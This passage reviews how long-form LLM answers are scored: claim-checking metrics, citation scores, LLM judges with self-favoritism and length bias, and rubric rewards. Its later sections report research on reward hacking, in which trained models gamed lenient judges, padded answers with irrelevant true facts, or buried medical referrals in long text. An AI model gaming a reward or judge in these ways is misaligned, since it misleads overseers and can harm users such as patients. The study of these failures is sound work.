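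Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the same method with GPT-5 as the checker, describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is a lower threshold. Under either rule, adding a model to the comparison can change the other models' scores.

F1@K also has the same weakness for padding as ROUGE-L. While S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

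F1@K = 2S/(n + K).

This is the ROUGE-L formula with claims in place of words and K in place of the reference length. Adding claims therefore raises the score whenever the share of them that is supported is above half the current score, which is 20% for the short answer. If the system adds three supported claims and seven unsupported ones, the score rises from 0.40 to 16/35, or 0.46.

This kind of recall makes most sense when the question asks for a lot of detail. *FactAlign* (2024) sets K to 100 and, like SAFE, adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every question. Without that request, a model would lose points for a brief answer to a simple question.

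### Deciding what counts as a claim

The score also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including content nobody could verify. Song and colleagues give the example of an explanation that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. A search won't find evidence for the comparison, so a helpful analogy can lower the score.

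Splitting sentences too finely causes a different problem, because it produces trivial claims that are easy to support and count as much as the others. For example, SAFE turned a sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

*VERISCORE* therefore extracts only verifiable claims, and uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each one refers to. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's last step, which removes irrelevant claims, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAFE.

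Explanations remain difficult to check. For example, a sentence might argue that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The sentence loses its meaning if a program splits it into separate claims, but if the program keeps it whole, it is hard to find one search result that confirms it.

Annotators who checked 320 claims against Google results labelled 55% as supported and only 3% as contradicted. The results were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a precision of 55% doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false. An answer about an obscure subject can score badly because search engines cover the subject poorly.

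### Citation recall and precision

If a system cites its sources, a program can check the answer against them instead of searching for evidence. ALCE, the benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, measures citation recall and citation precision. As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains them, recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages taken together. For precision, the program removes one cited passage at a time and checks whether the others still support the sentence, to find citations that contribute nothing.

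Suppose an answer about white boats has four sentences. The first cites two passages, one about reflective paint that supports it and one about boat racing that doesn't. The second cites one passage that supports it, and the last two cite nothing. Citation recall is 50% because two of the four sentences have support, and citation precision is 67% because two of the three citations are useful.

These scores would easily have detected the random-document swap that barely changed the 2021 system's ROUGE-L. That system didn't cite anything, but one can treat the passages it read as the sources for each sentence. When it received random Wikipedia passages, it still recommended a Faraday cage, which those passages almost certainly didn't mention, so citation recall would have been close to zero. Recall would probably have been low with the retrieved passages too, which would have shown the problem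 without a swap.

Unlike KILT's combined score, citation recall compares the answer with its sources and needs no reference answer. It measures whether a passage supports a sentence, but this doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since a system could write from memory and look for matching sources afterwards.

Programs that decide whether a passage supports a sentence are fairly accurate. ALCE's program agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of judgments for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. It can't recognise partial support, and the annotators considered about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant to be relevant.

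An answer can have perfect citation scores and still be irrelevant or wrong. A page of accurate, fully supported statements about boat racing would not answer the question about paint. The sources themselves can also be wrong, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They add that checking citations skips claims without a citation, which often combine several sources.

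An unchecked citation is weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In the Perplexity biographies that Min and colleagues examined, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

### Scoring by required facts

One way to deal with irrelevance is to decide in advance which facts a good answer needs. Researchers in information retrieval call these facts "nuggets". For the jellyfish question, the nuggets might be that jellyfish have a simple nervous system, that much of their behaviour is innate and that they don't need a brain to survive. The score is the share of nuggets that the answer contains, in any wording, so accurate statements about other sea animals don't raise it.

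The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, used nuggets in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Lin's human judges graded summaries in a similar way. ASQA's exact match is a simple version of the same method, with short answers as the nuggets. A nugget score measures recall, so another check is needed to penalize false additions.

Scoring a report by the key points it covers also requires a list of points for every question, but language models can now write one. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studies ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. Its developers used a language model to collect and merge candidate points for each question, much as recent TREC competitions do. The benchmark averages four scores: the share of these points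 that a report covers, the share of its paragraphs that address the question, citation recall and citation precision. The developers added the relevance score because they noticed that such systems go off topic more often than they make things up.

Hwang and colleagues had four computer scientists rate pairs of reports on 20 questions close to their own fields. The automatic scores agreed with the experts' ratings on 58% of pairs for coverage, 63% for citation recall, 50% for citation precision and 43% for relevance. These figures are modest, though better than they look because ties were a third possible outcome. The experts and the program disagreed on citations partly because they had checked different claims. When both judged the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for recall and 75% for precision.

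Experts did not always prefer reports with better coverage. On the 20 questions, the coverage score matched their overall preferences only 25% of the time. In a larger sample of 600 judgments, it matched them 47% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 55% of the time. The experts valued different things, as did those in the study by Xu and colleagues.

### Long research reports

The biographies in *FActScore* were about 110 to 150 words long. By 2026, systems were writing research reports that could contain hundreds of claims, many of them technical and drawn from several papers. Huang and colleagues tested whether experts and programs could check such reports.

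The researchers recruited specialists with PhD-level training, who chose reports on questions they had written about their own research areas. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

That is a poor result, because rejecting every claim would have scored about 84%. Only 23 claims were sound, so most of the roughly 56 wrong judgments must have been on planted errors. These errors imitated those of real systems, such as a conclusion that goes slightly beyond the evidence. Checking one such claim properly can take hours, so the score might be higher for cruder errors.

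The experts did much better when they could see a checking program's verdicts and evidence. In three further rounds, they reviewed the output of increasingly capable programs and decided whether to change their own labels. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%, and they rarely adopted a program's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues used the resulting labels to test several automatic checkers on 621 claims. All the checkers in the table use GPT-4.1. The last column gives the share of truly supported claims that each checker recognised.

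| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims recognised |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

By the paper's figures, about 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both SAFE and VeriScore. Both read only the snippets that a search engine returns, and they tend to label a claim unsupported when the snippets are inconclusive. GPT Researcher, a general research program that Huang and colleagues adapted for the test, instead accepts nearly every claim. DeepFact-Eval, their own checker, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details.

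A checker that recognizes only 41% of supported claims would give a flawless report a precision of 0.41. The claims it misses are probably not random, since simple and widely repeated facts are the easiest to find in a snippet. Comparing systems by this score could therefore favor reports that stick to well-known facts over those that explain recent research.

DeepFact-Eval's lead may be inflated, because two versions of it were among the programs whose verdicts the experts reviewed, so it helped shape the labels it was later tested on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can fit the benchmark to the tendencies of the programs involved. But DeepFact-Eval's verdicts also matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that it had no part in creating, so its lead probably isn't just an artefact.

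A better language model also helps. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5, and newer models would probably do better. Cost is a larger obstacle. The GPT-4.1 version costs $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together reduces this to $0.21 per claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### Factuality scores as rewards

Developers could use claim checkers as a training reward that doesn't depend on a reference answer or on what raters notice. Citation scores can serve a similar purpose. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), for example, evaluates its models on ALCE's measures of correctness and citation quality. But training on a score can also reward answers with flaws that the score doesn't measure.

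In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering factual questions, with VeriScore as part of the reward. They first had to speed up VeriScore, which took about two minutes per answer. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

Precision alone is an unsafe reward because an answer with one claim scores as high as an answer with fifty if all the claims are correct. This problem appeared even in the first stage of training, where the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, partly because it said less, and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

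Also rewarding detail gives a model another way to exploit the reward, which is to add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but told the reader almost nothing about Leon Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

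In *FActScore*, human annotators marked irrelevant facts, and these counted against the system. The automatic version checks only whether each fact is true, so it does not penalize true facts that are irrelevant.

The full reward has a term for each of these problems. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, it is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term is close to precision. The second term grows slowly with the number of supported claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and overall quality.

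For the two jellyfish answers, the first term is 5/6 = 0.83 for the short one and 16/21 = 0.76 for the fuller one. With λ = 0.01, the short answer still scores higher, 0.85 to 0.79. With λ = 0.1, the fuller one scores higher, 1.05 to 1.01. If μ is 0.1, an answer judged better than the reference model's gains 0.1, which is enough to reverse either result.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with each of several combinations. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

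| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Judging by these averages, F1@K would still rank either this model or the last one in the table first, depending on K, even though GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers to either model's.

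Surprisingly, the model trained only for precision produced more supported claims than the starting model. The "+ 1" in the first term may be one reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers, since a single correct claim scores 0.50 while fifty correct claims score 0.98.

Chen and colleagues chose the version that combined precision and quality as their main model, and it improved on the starting model in all three columns. That is encouraging, but no person checked the results. They say human verification would have been too expensive, and acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They reduced this risk by using different language models to run VeriScore in training and in testing, but the method was the same both times. If VeriScore misses the same kinds of supported claims as it did on research reports,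 training would teach the model to avoid making those claims.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. Its reward combines recall against a checklist of facts with the judgments of a model trained to assess whether claims are true. The checklist contains only facts that the starting model can already state correctly. As a result, the reward takes little compute and discourages guessing, but an answer gets no recall credit for a true and important fact that the starting model couldn't state.

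## Language models as judges, and rubrics as scores and rewards

A claim checker can give full marks to an answer that is entirely true but doesn't address the question. Catching this requires reading the question and the answer together. Researchers increasingly use an LLM judge for this, which is a large language model that receives a question, one or more answers and instructions, and returns a verdict.

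### Four ways to ask for a verdict

| Form | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single grade | The question and one answer | A number, such as 1 to 10 |
| Pairwise choice | The question and two answers | The better answer, sometimes with the option of a tie |
| Grading against a reference | Either of the above, plus a reference answer | A number or a choice |
| Grading item by item | The question, one answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion |

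All four can handle the cases that ROUGE-L scores wrongly. A capable model can draw on the fact that white paint reflects sunlight, so it should mark down the false answer about boats however many words it shares with the reference. It should also give no credit to an answer that only repeats the question five times.

Giving each answer a single grade takes the least work, but the numbers have no fixed meaning. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o grade ASQA answers, most of its scores were around 3, while most human scores were around 5. Having the judge choose between two answers avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether either answer is good. Judges also rarely call ties, even when allowed to. In LFQA-E, Fan, Ling and colleagues gave judges a reference answer and the option of a tie, and the best model they list recognised only 9.2% of the English pairs that annotators had called equal.

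A reference answer helps when the judge model lacks information about the subject. Unlike ROUGE-L, the judge can accept the same point in different words, but it may still mark down a sound explanation that isn't in the reference. Grading each rubric item separately shows which part of an answer failed, provided the items are good.

### Favoritism, length and unstable scores

Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 judge their own and one another's answers to ASQA questions. When Gemini was the judge, it beat GPT-4o 46.8% of the time and Claude 38.8% of the time. When the third model judged each pair, these figures fell to 25.6% and 16.3%, so Gemini favored its own answers by more than 20 percentage points. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but a bias this large could easily reverse the order of two models closer in quality.

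The judges were also lenient to long answers. They seldom gave them low marks, whereas people did, and on the open questions of ANTIQUE their scores rose with length more clearly than human ratings. (The paper's introduction denies any significant length bias in these judges, but its results and conclusion describe one.)

A judge's agreement with human ratings also depends on how its instructions are worded. Xian and colleagues tried nine prompts and measured how much each changed the rank correlation between GPT-4o's grades and human ratings. The average gain ranged from 5.5 points, for a prompt without grading criteria, to 12.4 points. No prompt was best for every model's answers, and all nine lowered the correlation for Mistral-7B's answers.

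A judge's rankings can also change with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. With GPT-4o as the judge on WikiEval, GPT-4o's own answers ranked fourth of ten models at temperature 0, sixth at 0.3 and second at 0.7. Its average score hardly changed, from 8.08 to 7.90 and 8.32, but the models ranked second to sixth were within 0.34 points of each other. On ASQA, where scores ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, temperature never changed the order. Small differences in judge scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, especially with only 50 questions.

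### Can a simple formula replace the judge?

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers from existing collections. On a sample of about 5,000, they compared LLM judges with logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. The regression uses nine scores for each answer and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

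P = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = Σ wⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ).

Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two answers' scores on feature j, and wⱼ is the weight the regression learned for that feature. Reward models use the same preference formula, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

| Predictor | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
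| GPT-4o with definitions of the nine features | 69.8% |

With roughly 1,400 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the five are practically tied.

Language models produced six of the regression's nine scores, including those for coherence and completeness, which have the largest positive weights (0.59 and 0.41). The regression is therefore partly an LLM judge, with the judgment split into separate scores and combined using fixed weights. Together, the scores predict human choices about as well as one overall verdict does, which is encouraging for rubrics. This doesn't show that simple measurements, such as word counts or grammar checks, would do as well.

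The preferences may be shallow. About 70% of the sampled labels come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but received a higher score. Voters may reward a clear or amusing comment without checking it. Factuality has a weight of only 0.05. If that weight applies to the paper's 1-to-5 scale, an answer whose claims are all supported would have a 55% chance of beating one with no supported claims when their other scores are equal.

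That could mean that voters ignored errors, but it could also reflect noise in the factuality score, which tends to shrink a feature's weight. The score comes from VeriScore, which often fails to recognise supported claims. Relevance has a negative weight (−0.31). Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but lose the vote. Overlap between the features could also explain it, since a regression can give one of two similar features a negative weight to correct for the other.

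The tie at 68% to 70% is therefore weak evidence that the judges are poor. Noisy votes would limit any predictor's accuracy, and nobody collected a second vote on the same pairs to measure how often people agree. In the smaller set of expert comparisons by Xu and colleagues, people agreed about 80% of the time and the better judges still fell short of that, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the judges' weakness.

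Other faults don't depend on the quality of the labels. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.0 points and Llama's by 1.7, but barely changed GPT-4o's. Many more verdicts may have changed than these differences show, because verdicts that became right cancel out verdicts that became wrong. The judges also sometimes chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. This happened in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable cases, 12.2% of Llama's and 15.3% of Gemini's. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.

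Jahan and colleagues also altered the wording of answers while trying to preserve their meaning. Replacing words with synonyms reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3%, and adding small spelling errors reduced it by about 11%. A person might also fairly mark down an answer for misspellings, but not for synonyms.

### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with a list of smaller ones. Practising physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test based on 5,000 health conversations. Having experts write rubrics is expensive, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o3-mini write them for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each rubric was guided by a reference answer, and the average rubric has 7.5 items.

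Each item has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer satisfies item j and 0 otherwise, the score is

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight.

One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity quickly is dangerous. Suppose one system does the calculation and recommends 780. Another writes only "Give about 150 mEq at first. This is a partial correction, because correcting too fast is risky."

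Two of the items have two parts. One requires the steps of the calculation and then the safer dose, and the other requires the answer to recognise severe acidosis and the need for caution. A strict judge rejects the full-dose answer on both items, while a lenient judge accepts it because it satisfies the first part of each.

| Item | Weight | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge | Safe dose |
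|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then the safer dose | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Recognises severe acidosis needing caution | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
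| Score (out of 5.3) | | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The safe answer scores well above the dangerous one with the strict judge, but slightly below it with the lenient judge. The rubric includes the right dose, the reason for it and a warning, but an answer that misses all three can make up the points on other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one grade from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation, as opposed to the explicit sum above. The judge can then decide that the wrong dose outweighs everything else, but the final grade is harder to explain.

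### Validating a rubric benchmark

Readers would want to know whether experts agree with such a score before trusting it. Hwang and colleagues studied how to check this for ScholarQA-CS2, which scores coverage using a rubric for each question. They had experts rank reports by six systems, three at a time, and compared the rankings with the benchmark's overall score.

The rank correlation between the experts and the benchmark was 0.40 for the systems' average results, which means they agreed on the order of about 70% of system pairs. For single reports it was 0.25, or about 63% of pairs. Both calculations leave out ties. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for checking a ranking of systems but not scores on individual reports.

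The evidence for the first half of that advice is rather weak. Removing one system, Elicit, raised the correlation between systems from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had converted every report to the same format, and they suspect this changed how readers perceived Elicit's reports. With so few systems, one formatting decision can change how good the benchmark appears.

Each criterion needs its own human ratings. The automatic coverage score rarely matched experts' overall preferences, but it had a correlation of 0.49 with the same experts' ratings of coverage. A researcher with only the overall preferences would have concluded that the score was useless.

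Experts' agreement with the judge also depends on how well they know the subject. In another round, each expert wrote questions about research they knew closely. Agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7%, but agreement on the overall score fell from 66.7% to 58.7%. Hwang and colleagues also showed experts the judge's reasons where they disagreed with it about relevance. Those with only a nearby specialty switched to the judge's verdict more often than those who knew the research closely. Testing a judge against people who know the field only moderately well could therefore make it look better than it is.

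Ties complicate comparisons with other benchmarks. The experts agree with each other 55% of the time, or 82.9% if they get half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Agreement is also higher when the systems differ greatly in quality.

Replacing the judge made little difference. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, matched the experts' overall preferences on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92, so they may share many errors, which averaging several judges wouldn't remove.

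Such checks are slow. A three-way comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 with ratings for each criterion. At the average pay of $31 an hour, having two experts rank the 200 sets of reports would have cost roughly $10,000.

### Rubric scores as a training reward

Rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to questions without a single checkable answer. A reward for mathematics is in effect a rubric with one item, which checks whether the final answer is correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rubric rewards and exact checks as complementary. It cites work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with exact checks for closed ones beat using either alone.

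Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini graded them with the rubric, and GRPO made the answers with above-average scores more likely. To see what the rubric added, they also trained models whose reward was either a single grade from 1 to 10 or a grade against a reference answer. The table shows results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. All the rubric rows use implicit aggregation.

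| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single grade | 23.9% |
| Grade against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric based on a reference answer scored 12 points higher than the single grade, but the reference answer alone gave about two-thirds of that gain. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference-based grade, but its lead was 0.3 points, which is negligible on 1,000 conversations.

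In a separate comparison, two parts of the rubric design did not help. Leaving out the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and leaving out the pitfalls had no effect. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model is bad at guessing which mistakes another model will make, so the pitfalls it lists rarely match actual mistakes.

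GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the tests, so a model that learned to produce answers it scores highly would do well on both. This is less of a problem for the results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the best rubric method beat the single grade by up to a relative 7%.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can't cover everything a model will try. So in *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) kept rewriting the rubrics while they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations.

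Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write a starting rubric that stays in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads a group of the model's new reports and adds positive items, which reward strengths or facts that the existing rubric lacks, and negative items, which penalise common faults, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look precise. GPT-4.1-mini grades each report on each item with 0, 0.5 or 1.

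The program then discards any item on which all the reports got the same grade, since such an item has no effect on GRPO training. Of the remaining items, it keeps those whose grades vary most.

The model averaged 53.9 on four tests of long answers after learning to imitate examples by GPT-5, and 65.6 after further training with the evolving rubrics. OpenAI Deep Research, a much more expensive commercial system, scored 64.9. All four tests also use rubrics, and experts agree with ScholarQA-CS2's verdicts on single reports only about half the time, so a lead of less than a point doesn't show that the model's reports were better.

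Shorter runs with fixed rubrics show how uneven the gains can be.

| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on ScholarQA-CS2, and every rubric lowered the score on ResearchQA. The training questions for these runs came from a single scientific source, which may partly explain this. The full run used more varied questions, lasted much longer and improved all four scores.

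Letting the rubrics evolve added up to two points to the average score, a modest share of the total gain. The method also doesn't need a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote the rubrics and graded the answers, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. But Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward in training didn't always lead to higher test scores.

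### Gaming the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A model is gaming the judge if the bias part of its score grows during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for this growth by grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger one. A constant bias produces a steady gap between the two judges' scores, but a widening gap means the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

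In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the stronger reference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items that the training judge had started to accept and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference models rejected.

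| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21% | Between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, about two-thirds of the apparent new successes were false by this strict standard. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so training still helped, but stopping earlier would have helped more. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising to the end.

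Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of an item, like the lenient judge in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but the three causes accounted for almost the same proportions.

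Because three frontier models are expensive to run, the paper also proposes a warning signal that doesn't require a judge. The model in training writes answers given the rubric, and a program measures how probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This measure correlated with the reference models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and always peaked within 100 steps of them. The training reward gave no such warning with the weaker judge, because it rose almost to the end.

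### Gaming the rubric itself

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, models grading the answers ranked the trained model above the original with the rubric but below it without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less concise, less relevant and less factually correct.

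*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a starker case in medicine. Training Qwen3-4B with the sum of rubric items as its reward raised its coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to test whether a response makes the right decision for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses on both sets of criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

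The paper shows the incentive by editing the original model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Mentioning a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved it by about one point, so the risky test and the missing advice carried essentially no penalty.

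Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because shortening the answers by 42% did not change the decision score. Scoring the unchanged items as one list, much like implicit aggregation, recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Grouping the items and counting a group only if all its items were met recovered about a third.

An example with ten equally weighted items shows why grouping helps. Suppose the model makes the right emergency decision 20% of the time and never reminds the patient to drink. If the items are summed, always adding the reminder raises the expected reward by 0.1. If the two items instead form a group that earns 0.2 only if both are met, and success on one doesn't affect the other, the reminder adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With the reminder always included, raising the rate of correct decisions to 100% adds 0.16 in the group but 0.08 in the sum.

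Points earned in one group can still make up for points lost in another. In the bicarbonate example, the four items about the calculation could form one group, worth 2.7, and the three about the safe dose another, worth 2.6. The lenient judge would then give the full-dose answer 0.51 and the safe one 0.49. The paper's method, ProRubric, therefore adds a failure clause to each group, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. If recommending the full dose cancelled the calculation group's points, the full-dose answer would score 0.

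ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0 and the decision score to 36.8. The decision score was 10.8 points higher than with the summed rubric but still 17.3 below that of the untrained model, whose cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute such reversals to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to how the items are added up. The size of the remaining loss suggests that aggregation is only part of the problem.

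The decline was not the same in every subject. Given pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs respectively, but almost always preferred the trained one in writing. In science, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 90.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it 1.2% of the time. Two judges from the same year disagreed almost completely about whether training had helped in science, and only people who know the science could tell which was right.
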